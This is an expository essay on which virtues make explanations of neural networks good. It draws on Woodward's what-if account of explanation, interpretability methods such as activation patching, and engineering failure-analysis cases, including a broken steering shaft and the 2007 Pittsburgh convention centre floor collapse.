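# Which explanatory virtues should explanations of neural networks maximise?

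## What an explanation of a neural network is asked to do

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Numbers enter at the input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at the output layer as a prediction, such as the probability that a scan shows a tumour or a score for every word that might come next in a sentence. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights beforehand by adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that people therefore specify how such a system learns but not what it learns.

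People call a neural network a black box even though anyone who has it can read off all of these numbers. Beisbart and Räz (2022) argue in *Philosophy of science at sea* that a scientist can know every weight and still fail to follow what happens, because so many units interact and their activity is hard to match to features that a person would recognise in the data.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a network already has an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold that it does. On the standard accounts, an explanation consists of something to be explained, the facts that explain it, and a deduction or causal story that connects the two. A full record of the network's weights and multiplications would seem to qualify, however long it is. On this view, an explanation that is too complex to understand, or that lacks some other virtue, is still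 an explanation. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction between explanation and understanding rather stipulative, since computer scientists who work to make networks explainable evidently do not think they already have the explanation. The disagreement matters little here. If Erasmus and colleagues are right, explanations are easy to come by, and the difficulty is in working out what makes one better than another.

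One view in the philosophy of science is that a good explanation lets its user answer what-if questions about how an outcome would have differed if some condition had been different. *Procedure for assessing the quality of explanations in failure analysis* (González Barman, 2022) applied that standard to a broken vehicle shaft and a collapse in a convention centre. Whether the standard suits neural networks as well depends partly on what explanations of networks look like.

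### The forms explanations take

Input attributions are among the earliest and most widely used explanations of neural networks. An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the output. For an image, the scores can form a saliency map, which highlights the most influential regions; for a loan application, they might rank income above age and postcode. Two popular methods are LIME, which fits a simple model that imitates the network near one input, and SHAP, which uses cooperative game theory to estimate each feature's contribution by comparing combinations of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) objects that attributions describe how sensitive the output is to the input but not how the network computes it, and that classifiers of comparable accuracy on the same dataset can yield quite different rankings. The difference in rankings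 is not necessarily a flaw, because two classifiers may reach the same accuracy by relying on different features, in which case their rankings should differ.

A circuit is an explanation at the level of parts. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) gives the usual description of a network as a graph. The nodes are components, either single neurons or larger blocks such as attention heads (which move information between positions in a text), and the edges carry activations between them. A circuit is a subset of the graph that carries out a particular task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, add that a full explanation of this sort needs both a set of components (the "where") and an interpretation of what their values represent (the "what"). Their example is a vision system that recognises rectangles, in which some modules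 detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last one checks that there are four right angles.

Labels for internal features are smaller explanations, each describing what a single internal quantity responds to. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line lengths and brackets. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now often use sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Each entry is a candidate feature. A person or another model looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and writes a label such as "inside a quotation".

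Two kinds of explanation in ordinary language are easily confused. A language model can explain its own answer when a user asks, or researchers can extract a model's activations and have an auxiliary model describe them in words. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) classifies these auxiliary models by their training. Natural language autoencoders train to reconstruct the activations, LatentQA and Activation Oracles train on question-and-answer pairs about the text the original model was processing, and Patchscopes and SelfIE need no extra training. Explanations in words are the easiest to read, which makes them easy to trust too much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats worded rationales, like saliency maps, as useful clues that are not mechanistic explanations by themselves, and requires an explanation of mechanism to survive interventions.

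### Ablation and patching

Intervening on a system means setting one part of it to a chosen value and observing how the rest responds. The bluntest intervention on a network is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to a run by overwriting its activation with zero or with the activation's average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

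Ablation is imprecise because activations carry many pieces of information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Wiping out a component will damage the answer if the component handled any of this information.

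Patching lets a researcher vary one property of the prompt and hold the others fixed. She runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one activation with its value from the Louvre run and lets the later components compute as usual from their new inputs. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, the patched component handles information about the landmark, because the two prompts differ only in the landmark. She repeats this for each component of interest. If she replaced the Louvre sentence with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same steps would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt.

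*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses M_A(x, a) to denote the output of model M on input x when component A takes the value a in place of its ordinary value A(x). Ablation and patching both fit this notation and differ in where a comes from. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some authors count ablation as a kind of patching, but in this report patching always means copying a value from another run.

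Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one shows which activations suffice to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows which ones the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how these results can differ. If a component works only when A and B are both in the right state, spoiling either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still wrong. If either A or B is enough, restoring one works, but spoiling only one has no effect because the other is still intact. A researcher who copies in only one direction can therefore miss real parts of a circuit.

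Such redundancy occurs in trained models. Researchers have studied a circuit that completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". When they ablate one of the attention heads that normally supply the name, a backup head supplies it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this kind of compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so ablation still shows that the original component matters but understates how much.

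### Changed input, changed state, changed network

What-if questions about a network differ in what they suppose has changed. Some suppose a different input to the same network, such as "What would the model have answered if the prompt had named the Louvre?" Anyone with access to the model can answer such a question by entering the changed prompt.

A question about a changed internal state is about what a network would do if an activation were altered during a run while the prompt and weights stayed the same. Ablation and patching both make this kind of change, which lasts only for that run. The altered state may be one that no input would ever produce, in which case the network's response may reveal little about how it ordinarily works. Heimersheim and Nanda see it as an advantage of patching that it tends to take the model less far from its usual conditions than ablation does.

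Questions about a changed network concern what the model would do with different weights or parts, for example after another round of training or after an engineer edits one of its stored facts. Training-data attribution, another form of explanation, belongs here too, because it concerns the network that would have resulted if certain examples had been missing from training.

Changing a network's state can have the same effect as changing the network itself. Setting a component's output to zero on every run gives the same results as removing that component. The results differ if training resumes after the removal, because the remaining weights adjust to compensate, and the ablation experiment doesn't include that adjustment. An explanation can also be useful for one kind of question and not for another. A saliency map might help someone predict how the network will respond to a retouched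 photograph, but not help an engineer predict what will happen if she deletes a layer.

### Virtues and evidence

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two research groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and produced what appeared to be valid explanations of the same model, yet proposed mechanisms that are inconsistent with each other. Choosing between such explanations depends on the evidence that each is true and on their virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another. Precision, generality and faithfulness are virtues in this sense. Faithfulness is the agreement between an explanation and the computation that the network actually performs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats it as how well an explanation fits a model. Faithfulness comes in degrees and is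 the virtue closest to truth, but a claim that an explanation is faithful still needs evidence.

Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, separates explanatory virtues from evidence. How well a hypothesis would explain if it were true doesn't show whether it is true, which has to be investigated separately. He draws a parallel with prediction. A fortune teller who tells a client that something important will happen to them within the year will probably be right, but the prediction is nearly worthless because it is so vague. Conversely, it would be very convenient if a few genes were enough to predict schizophrenia, but that is no reason to believe they are, and in fact very many genes are involved, each with a small effect.

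*Evaluating Explanations* takes the opposite view and defines virtues as properties that reliably indicate truth. Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list of virtues includes statistical accuracy, the probability of the observed data given the explanation, which Woodward would presumably count as evidence. The substantive disagreement is about qualities an explanation has before any data come in, such as simplicity and precision, and Woodward has the better case there. There is no generally accepted argument that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and adding content to a hypothesis can never make it more probable.

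The feature label "names of rivers" supports more definite predictions than "something to do with geography", so it is the better label if both are true. But its definiteness is no evidence that the feature responds to rivers. To find that out, someone has to run the network on texts about rivers, lakes and mountains and check when the feature activates.

### Words that change meaning between fields

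The names of the virtues come from several fields, and "robustness" means different things in different fields. *Dissecting explanatory power* (Ylikoski and Kuorikoski, 2010) lists precision, factual accuracy and non-sensitivity among the dimensions of a good explanation. Non-sensitivity is roughly what other writers call robustness, and an explanation has more of it if changes in background conditions disturb it less. Interpretability researchers worry instead that an explanation might depend on incidental choices of method. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that changing the metric or the way the prompt was corrupted could lead to disparate results.

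| Word | Philosophy of explanation | Engineering | Machine learning | Sense used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | How little an explanation depends on background conditions (Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's non-sensitivity) | A part or system keeps working when loads and conditions vary | A model's outputs stay correct when someone perturbs its inputs | An explanation stays the same when details that should not matter change |
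| Precision | How tightly an explanation constrains what one should expect to observe (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | How closely repeated measurements agree | The share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct | How narrowly an explanation fixes what the network will do |
| Accuracy | Whether the explanation has its facts right; for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the probability it gives to the observed data | In failure analysis, the degree to which an explanation includes the factors that make a difference to the outcome | The share of a model's predictions that are correct | The failure-analysis sense for explanations, the machine-learning sense for models |

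A related term, simulation precision, is the share of predictions drawn from an explanation that match the model's behaviour. It is closer to precision in the machine-learning sense than in the philosophical sense. A vague explanation that yields only a few safe predictions can have high simulation precision yet leave most of the model's behaviour undetermined.

### Two networks with the same behaviour

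Two very small networks make many of these distinctions easier to handle. The example uses three inputs, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1, and the rule "a AND (b OR c)". An alarm follows this rule if it sounds when somebody has armed it (a) and either the door (b) or the window (c) is open.

- Network 1 has a hidden layer of two units. One holds a, copied from the input, and the other holds h = (b OR c). The output is a AND h.
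- Network 2 also has a hidden layer of two units. They hold u = (a AND b) and v = (a AND c). The output is u OR v.

The two networks give the same output for all eight combinations of their three binary inputs, so an observer who could only set the inputs and read the output could not tell them apart. Internally, however, only Network 1 contains a unit that stands for "door or window open".

Méloux and colleagues found a harder version of the problem in networks they had trained themselves. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated the candidate explanations and found, within a single network, many different circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly and two rival algorithms that both passed a strict test by intervention. The wiring of Networks 1 and 2 is known from the start, so anyone can check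 a proposed explanation directly against it.

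## Judging an explanation by the what-if questions it answers

Suppose somebody has armed the alarm and opened the door but left the window shut. Network 1 receives a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, and returns 1. The rule "output = a AND (b OR c)", together with those three values, explains this output. We can also use the rule to work out that the output would have been 0 if nobody had armed the alarm, or if the door had stayed shut.

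In an earlier book, *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward defined explanation by this ability. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) quotes his definition and applies it to machine learning. Explaining why a variable Y has the value y requires a generalisation that relates changes in another variable X to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must yield y when someone intervenes to set X to x, and it must correctly yield a different value of Y for at least one other value of X.

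Requiring a different outcome rules out irrelevant factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the standard example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Similarly, in the alarm example, the window is irrelevant when the alarm is armed and the door is open, because the output is 1 whether the window is open or shut.

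An intervention on X must also affect Y only through X. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, discuss a plant whose height depends on how much water it receives. If a gardener waters the plant with a high-pressure hose that damages it, we learn little about how height depends on water. Patching can go wrong similarly when the copied activation carries information other than the property the researcher meant to vary.

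### How far a generalisation holds

Hitchcock and Woodward's plant roughly obeys the formula

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where Y is the height, X₁ the amount of water, X₂ the amount of fertiliser and U the error from unknown sources. This is no law of nature, but it correctly answers some what-if questions, so it explains. It just doesn't explain very deeply. A theory of the plant's physiology would presumably still hold in conditions where the straight-line formula breaks down. Hitchcock and Woodward measure depth by this range of changes under which a generalisation continues to hold, which they call its invariance.

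An explanation can answer a wider range of what-if questions if it turns a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law, h = (4.9 m/s²)t², relates the height of a fall to the time it takes. It fails for drops from very great heights and for drops on Mars. Newton's laws still work in both cases because they include the planet's mass and radius, so we can use them to calculate the number that replaces 4.9 on Mars. Hitchcock and Woodward think this kind of extension is perhaps the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another.

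A generalisation that holds over a wide range of values, but with many gaps, does not count as explanatory. They construct an altered version of Galileo's law that is right at a handful of chosen heights and wrong in between, and they deny that it explains anything. They therefore require a generalisation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. An account of a language model that fits twenty hand-picked prompts but fails on slight rewordings of them would not meet this requirement either.

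An explanation doesn't become deeper by applying to more kinds of thing. If we joined Galileo's law to a law about gases with an "and", the combined law would apply to more systems, but we would learn nothing new about what the time of a fall depends on. By the same reasoning, Hitchcock and Woodward hold that an explanation of a biological neural circuit is no deeper if the circuit occurs in both snails and humans than if it occurs in only one species of snail. Buijsman disagrees and counts the number of models an explanation applies to as part of its generality. Hitchcock and Woodward seem right about the case they describe. If we found the same circuit in ten more language models, we would learn nothing new about what the original model would do, although the finding would help someone who has to explain another model.

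### Five dimensions

In *Dissecting explanatory power*, Ylikoski and Kuorikoski divide the goodness of an explanation more finely, into non-sensitivity, precision, factual accuracy, degree of integration and cognitive salience. An example from Buijsman makes these easier to tell apart. An image classifier gave the label "banana" to a photograph of a dragonfly resting on a yellow shovel. When the shovel was red or blue in an otherwise identical picture, the classifier labelled it correctly. Suppose someone explains the mistake with the rule that the classifier labels an image "banana" whenever it is mostly yellow.

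The yellow rule has more non-sensitivity if it works for photographs taken under any lighting than if it works only in daylight.

Precision depends on how finely one describes the outcome. The yellow rule might explain why the classifier answered "banana" rather than "dragonfly", but it can't explain why "banana" received a score of 0.8 rather than 0.7. An explanation of the exact score would rule out more alternatives.

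An explanation loses factual accuracy when it leaves out or distorts what happens. The yellow rule treats "mostly yellow" as a sharp boundary and ignores shape, which presumably has some influence. The simplification may be worthwhile, but the rule will give wrong answers about images near the boundary.

Degree of integration is how well an explanation connects with other knowledge. Someone who links the yellow rule to the pictures of bananas in the training data can draw on what researchers know about training and start to say what the classifier would have learned from pictures of green bananas.

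Cognitive salience is how easily people can grasp an explanation and reason with it. "Mostly yellow" is easy to use, whereas a list of colour values for every pixel is not, even if both support the same answers. *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality* (2019) similarly argues that mathematics contributes to the generality of physical explanations only by making information about physical dependencies easier for people to grasp. Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, separates how an explanation relates to reality from how it relates to the people who use it. Factual accuracy concerns the first relation and cognitive salience the second, so the same explanation of a network can be better for one reader than for another.

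### Why the number of answers is not enough

Ylikoski and Kuorikoski assess every dimension by the range of what-if questions that an explanation answers and by the theoretical and practical importance of those questions. If only the number of answers mattered, few explanations would be better than a table listing the network's output for every possible input. Buijsman concludes that such a table would be a poor explanation. The table for the alarm has eight rows and is easy to read, but one for a network with a hundred binary inputs would have more than 10³⁰ rows.

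According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franklin-Hall and Weslake make a related criticism of Woodward. They argue that a description at the most detailed level will always answer more what-if questions, so his account implies that such a description is always the best explanation. That would be unwelcome in a case like lung cancer. Smoking causes the disease through many carcinogens, each of which accounts for only some cases, and a doctor who wants to prevent it is better served by knowing about smoking than about any one of them.

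A coarser variable can also make the details beneath it irrelevant to a particular question. In Network 1, once we know that h = 1, the output is the same whether the door or the window was open, so someone who only wants to know about the output can ignore b and c.

But abstraction can also go too far. In Woodward's example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet object. "Because the object was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at other reds too. Franklin-Hall considers a third explanation, "because it was stimulating", where something is stimulating if it is red, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or an electrical signal to the cerebellum. This covers more situations but is plainly worse. Choosing the right level of detail requires knowing which changes the person asking cares about.

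### From philosophy to machine learning

Buijsman's version of the definition treats the network as a function b from inputs to outputs. A rule G explains the output for an input X₁ if G(X₁) is within a chosen error ε of b(X₁), and G(X₂) is also within ε of b(X₂) for at least one other input X₂ whose output b(X₂) differs from b(X₁). He judges explanations that meet this minimum by how abstract their variables are, how widely they apply and how accurate they are.

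Several popular tools do not meet this definition. A saliency map shows which pixels matter but not how altering those pixels would change the output. Buijsman still thinks such maps are useful for finding faults. He mentions a classifier that attended to fingers when identifying a tench, because the training photographs nearly always showed anglers holding the fish. Another tool, LORE, gives a rule for the actual decision and separate counterfactual cases. In his example, a clerk under 26 with no car and an income of 800 does not get a loan, but would get one with an income above 900. This does not tell an applicant with an income of 850 whether they would get the loan.

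For the same reason, he denies that a single counterfactual case is enough. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. If the Earth had been sufficiently heavier, the ball would have fallen to the ground before reaching the window. This helps only a listener who already knows how gravity works and can supply the general rule herself.

The user studies he cites give this view mixed support. Van der Waa and colleagues found that people who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision did no better than people who saw no explanation. People who received a rule got better at identifying the deciding factor but not at predicting what the system would do, which is the ability Woodward's standard ought to improve. The researchers suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each covered only one decision. That's plausible, especially as Lim and colleagues had earlier found that rules led to the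 most accurate predictions.

In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) tried to quantify the philosophical dimensions. They left out one of the five, precision, and added fidelity, their word for faithfulness. They needed it because philosophers usually assume that the explanations they compare are true, while explanations produced by software often only approximate the model.

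"Effective complexity" is the closest of their measures to a what-if question. It is the smallest number of features that one must hold fixed to keep the prediction the same, within a chosen tolerance, when all the others vary. If the number is four, the user knows she can change everything except those four features without much effect. Their "non-sensitivity" counts the features that a method wrongly reports as used or unused by the model, so it tests faithfulness and has little to do with Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's non-sensitivity.

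They also ran LIME on a decision tree that identified which of twelve copyists had written a sample of the Avila Bible. They could check LIME's explanation against the tree's rules, which are readable. In one sample, the three randomly chosen features they overwrote with a meaningless value included the distance between columns, which the tree relied on, and LIME's explanation was wrong. Yet LIME's own score for how well it fitted the tree near that sample rose from 0.13 to 0.39. This is one sample from one small tree, but it shows that a better fit score does not guarantee a better explanation.

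### Counting questions about continuous variables

If an applicant's income can take any value, there are infinitely many what-if questions about it. An explanation that is correct for incomes from £20,000 to £60,000 then answers as many questions as one that is correct from £20,000 to £80,000. The wider one is still better, other things being equal, because it answers every question the narrower one does, plus others. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski make this kind of comparison in *Dissecting explanatory power*, where they call one explanation strictly less sensitive than another if it is less sensitive to at least one change in background conditions and more sensitive to none.

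Many pairs of explanations cannot be ranked like this. Suppose one covers incomes from £20,000 to £60,000 and a second covers incomes from £40,000 to £100,000. The second range is wider in pounds but narrower on a logarithmic scale, which is at least as natural for incomes, because it spans a factor of 2.5 while the first spans a factor of 3. Computers store only finitely many values, so in principle one could count the questions, but for an image classifier nearly all of them would be about pictures of random noise.

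Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that when two ranges overlap, it may be reasonable to prefer the one in which the actual value is more central. For an applicant who earns £42,000, that favours the explanation covering £20,000 to £60,000, which can answer questions about both a rise and a fall in her pay. If she only wants to know what a very large pay rise would do, the rival explanation is more useful. So Woodward's standard ranks only some explanations against each other, and someone has to decide which questions matter before the rest can be ranked.

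### Mathematical functions and causes

Buijsman raises a different difficulty in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. Woodward's definition is about causes, but strictly speaking, a neural network's inputs do not cause its outputs, any more than 2 and 2 cause 4. The network is a mathematical function, and the software that implements it is an abstract specification that many different machines can run. Erasmus and colleagues had described the passage of signals through a network's layers as a causal process, and Buijsman replies that this is true of the computer but not of the network.

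He keeps most of Woodward's account but replaces causation with counterfactual dependence. A researcher can set an input or an internal value herself, so that it no longer depends on anything else, and the change can affect the output only through the function. This very nearly meets Woodward's requirements for an intervention.

The direction of explanation is harder to recover. Suppose the door is open but nobody has armed the alarm, so that a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 and the output is 0. Setting a to 1 is the only change to a single input that makes the output 1. So it seems true that if the output had been 1, somebody would have armed the alarm. But the output does not explain why nobody did. Buijsman gets the direction from the order of execution. Any machine that runs the network computes the hidden layer before the output, and overwriting the output does not change the inputs.

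This is good enough for ablation and patching, which researchers carry out on physical computers anyway. Hitchcock and Woodward had already suggested extending their view to non-causal explanations, such as the claim that stable planetary orbits depend on the number of dimensions of space. Buijsman admits that the order of execution does not help with every explanation of a network. For example, a theorem shows that, except in special cases, no classifier can simultaneously satisfy three common definitions of fairness between two groups. The theorem explains why engineers keep running into the trade-off, but the explanation has no sequence of steps to give it a direction.

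### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if she earned £45,000. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the search for such a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. Given a model f and an input x with output y, find the input x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ ≠ y,

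where d measures the distance between two inputs and y′ is the desired output. If x is a photograph instead of a loan application, the same search produces an adversarial example: an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but to which the classifier confidently gives the wrong label. The loan case looks like an explanation and the altered photograph looks like a mystery, though the mathematics is identical.

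Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations of this kind, offered two ways to distinguish them from adversarial examples. They argued that research on adversarial examples used unsuitable measures of distance, which favoured tiny changes to many variables, and that the altered images were not possible images of the real world. Browne and Swift reject both arguments. Su and colleagues could usually change a classifier's answer by altering a single pixel, so the changes need not involve many variables. Other researchers have printed adversarial images and photographed them with poor cameras, and the photographs still fooled the classifier.

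Browne and Swift conclude that the quality of an explanation depends on whether its variables mean something to the reader, as income does to a loan applicant. The redness of one pixel means nothing to anybody. They think the same search could produce good explanations if researchers ran it on meaningful features inside the network. In their hypothetical example, a network labels an image "building" because a neuron that responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, and would have labelled it "car" if the activation had been 0.87.

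Such a reader needs meaningful variables, but they aren't sufficient. The mass of the Earth is a meaningful variable, but mentioning it doesn't explain the broken window to someone who knows nothing about gravity. The yellow shovel is more helpful because its colour is meaningful and also suggests a general rule. An adversarial example can still be useful, because it correctly answers a what-if question about pixels, and an engineer defending the classifier against attack may care about that question most.

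Sparse autoencoders have since produced many labelled candidate features, but a counterfactual explanation that uses a label can't be more accurate than the label. If the hubcap neuron also responds to dinner plates, the explanation will mislead anyone who uses it to predict how the network will respond to a picture of a restaurant.

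## How failure analysis in mechanical and civil engineering ranks explanations

Engineers who investigate failures usually know what they want an explanation for, which makes it easier to decide which what-if questions matter. After a machine breaks, a court may want to know who should pay, while the manufacturer wants to know how to build the next one. González Barman uses such aims to rank explanations, in a procedure with five steps:

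1. Write the explanation as structural equations.
2. List the what-if questions that a person with the given aim needs to answer.
3. Check which of those questions the equations answer.
4. Compare the explanation with altered versions of itself, such as one that leaves out a factor.
5. Validate the explanation against the evidence and recommend changes.

A structural equation gives what a variable depends on. The two lines that defined Network 1, h = (b OR c) and output = a AND h, are structural equations. They have a direction, so opening the door changes h, but overwriting h does not open the door.

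Writing an explanation this way exposes its gaps. For example, "the shaft broke because the crash was violent" is plausible but omits how much gentler the crash would have had to be for the shaft to survive.

### A broken steering shaft

González Barman's mechanical case is a steering shaft that broke in a road vehicle involved in a collision. Such a break can cause a collision or result from one, and the manufacturer's liability could depend on which happened. So an investigator needs to know, among other things, whether the collision was strong enough to break the shaft.

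The shaft had a hard outer layer, the case, around a softer core. Both resist twisting, so the torque that the whole shaft can withstand is the sum of two contributions:

T = T_core + T_case = 20.6 + 9.8 = 30.4 MN mm.

Torque is force multiplied by the length of the lever arm on which it acts. One MN mm is the torque of a million newtons on an arm one millimetre long. Here the arm was 250 mm long, so the force needed to break the shaft was

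F = T / L = 30.4 MN mm / 250 mm ≈ 0.122 MN,

or about 12.4 tonnes-force (the weight of 12.4 tonnes). The force of the collision was about 100 tonnes-force, roughly eight times as much.

These equations show what would have happened under other conditions. The shaft would still have broken at half the collision force, but not at a tenth of it. If the arm had been twice as long, 6.2 tonnes-force would have been enough to break the shaft, and if the case had contributed nothing, the core would have given way at about 8.4 tonnes-force.

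Estimates of the force in a collision are rough, so the investigator needs a model that gives the right answer even when the estimate is well off. González Barman therefore treats robustness as the virtue to maximise in this case. By robustness he means the range of values the model covers, here values of the force. This is close to Hitchcock and Woodward's invariance and has little to do with whether an explanation survives a change of research method. Extra detail would add little, because better measurements of the steel might move the threshold from 12.4 to 11 or 14, and a force of 100 is far above all of these.

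He compares this model with a cruder one, but the paper's figures for the cruder model are inconsistent. A torque of 16.3 MN mm over the same 250 mm arm corresponds to about 6.6 tonnes-force, yet the paper gives 60. If 6.6 is right, the cruder model wrongly predicts that the shaft breaks at forces between 6.6 and 12.4 tonnes-force. If 60 is right, it wrongly predicts that the shaft survives forces between 12.4 and 60, so an investigator who learned that the force was 50 would reach the wrong conclusion.

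On either reading, both models make the same prediction for a force of 100, and the more detailed model predicts correctly for more of the other forces, provided that its threshold is right. But we can only compare them qualitatively, because without knowing which figure is mistaken, we can't tell how much better the more detailed model is, or even in which direction the other model is wrong.

The better model shows that the collision was enough to break a sound shaft, but someone still has to examine the broken surface to find out whether the shaft was sound beforehand. A crack that grows slowly over months leaves different marks from a sudden overload.

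### The joint in the convention centre

The civil engineering case is a floor collapse at the David L. Lawrence Convention Center in Pittsburgh. According to a case study from UNC Charlotte, the building measures roughly 265 by 174 metres and has an expansion joint about 146 metres from its west end. Large buildings need such joints because they shrink in the cold. An unrestrained steel frame 146 metres long shortens by about 1.75 millimetres for every degree Celsius it cools. At this joint, bolts passed through slots and were supposed to slide along them as the gap opened and closed.

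On 5 February 2007, one of these connections failed beneath a loading dock. The outdoor temperature was about −3 °F (−19 °C), according to Penn State. A section of floor about 9 by 18 metres fell away. A lorry sank into the hole and stuck between the remaining slabs, but nobody was hurt.

A simple model of the joint needs three variables: the movement M that the change in temperature calls for, the room R that the bolts have to slide, and the tension S in the weld. They are related by

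S = 0 if M ≤ R, and S = k(M − R) if M > R,

where k is the stiffness of the connection. The weld tears when S exceeds its strength.

In this model, either a warmer day or a longer slot would have saved the weld. The first claim is plausible, but the second is probably wrong, because the bolts did not slide freely. Architectural Record's *News Highlights of the Week* (2008) reported that Wiss, Janney, Elstner Associates, the firm that investigated the collapse, judged the slotted connection inappropriate given the friction that temperature changes would produce, and also found the wrong type of steel. WDUQ News' *Three parties to blame in convention center failure* (2008) reported that the slots were rough, so the bolts had to ride up over bumps. Lengthening a slot would not help if the bolt was stuck. To tell which repairs would work, an engineer has to add friction to the model, so that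 R stands for the room the bolts can actually use.

González Barman holds that explanations meant to guide redesign should maximise accuracy, which in failure analysis means including the factors that make a difference. If an explanation omits such a factor, engineers won't think to change it, and the factor may also stop their other changes from working.

An earlier failure at the same joint shows the harm an omission can cause. In 2005 a neighbouring beam dropped about 2.5 inches (6 centimetres), and engineers blamed a single over-tight bolt. The construction magazine ENR reported that they then fitted that beam with a seat, a ledge that supports it from below. The diagnosis had some basis, since an over-tight bolt does stop a joint from sliding. But it implied that the other connections were safe if their bolts were not too tight, and the beam that fell in 2007 still had no seat. ENR's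 source said the beams on either side of it stayed up because they had seats.

Officials quickly treated the second failure as a one-off too. *Convention center collapse 'isolated incident'* (Houser, 2007) reports that ten days after the collapse, the mayor called it an isolated incident and said the building's structure was intact. WJE traced the failure to a type of connection, so its explanation had implications for every connection of that type. WJE's *David L Lawrence Convention Center* describes how the firm then assessed the rest of the building and recommended retrofitting all the beam ends like the one that failed.

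The repair put steel seats with Teflon pads under the replacement beam and 25 others. According to Architect Magazine's *Beam Failure at Pittsburgh Convention Center Fixed*, drawings of the building had already shown these seats, but the builders had not installed them. The Teflon reduces friction, which keeps the tension in the connection low, and the seat holds the beam up even if the connection breaks. This second effect makes the repair's success weaker evidence for the explanation, because a seat would have prevented the collapse whatever had broken the weld. In 2005, engineers chose the right repair for one beam based on a wrong diagnosis.

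### One collapse, several explanations

Explanations of the same collapse can differ because they make different comparisons. UPI (2007) reported an independent engineer's conclusion that the cold was mainly responsible. Citing the cold compares the day of the collapse with milder days and helps explain why the floor fell when it did. Citing the over-tight bolt of 2005 compares a joint as assembled with the joint as designed. Citing the missing seats compares the connection with a better one. A designer can learn directly what to build only from this last comparison, but she also needs to know about the cold to work out how much movement the joint must allow.

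Liability raises another set of what-if questions, such as whether the floor would have held if the steel fabricator had done its work properly. WJE advised the building's owner on litigation as well as on repairs. The owner settled with several firms for $4.78 million, and Claims Journal (2009) reported that the firms did not admit wrongdoing. The parties could therefore agree on who would pay without agreeing on an explanation, but an engineer has to rely on one to choose a repair.

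### Predicting the behaviour of a redesigned system

Philosophers of engineering use the term redesign utility for how well an explanation helps to predict how a modified system will behave. The typical question is what would happen if engineers replaced a component with one that has a different property. Engineers faced such a question when a rotating assembly for the Hubble Space Telescope produced too much heat. The rotor's rapid spin put a heavy load on the bearings, the load deformed the balls inside them, and the deformed balls caused friction. From this, the engineers could predict that larger balls would deform less and produce less heat.

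To have redesign utility, an explanation must do more than answer questions about the existing system. When an engineer asks how a different force would affect the steering shaft, the shaft stays the same, so the same equations apply. Replacing a component may change the equations. An engineer who fits larger balls also has to know whether they leave enough space for everything else.

An explanation can be right about a defect and still be a poor guide to the next design. When Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones began to catch fire in 2016, the company blamed batteries from one supplier and switched to another, whose batteries also failed. The safety company UL examined both kinds and found deformed corners in the first, and missing insulation tape and sharp protrusions in the second. But its explanations of both failures also included a thin separator, the layer that keeps the electrodes apart.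 If Samsung had mentioned the separator in its first explanation, its engineers would have had a reason to check the separators in the new batteries before selling them.

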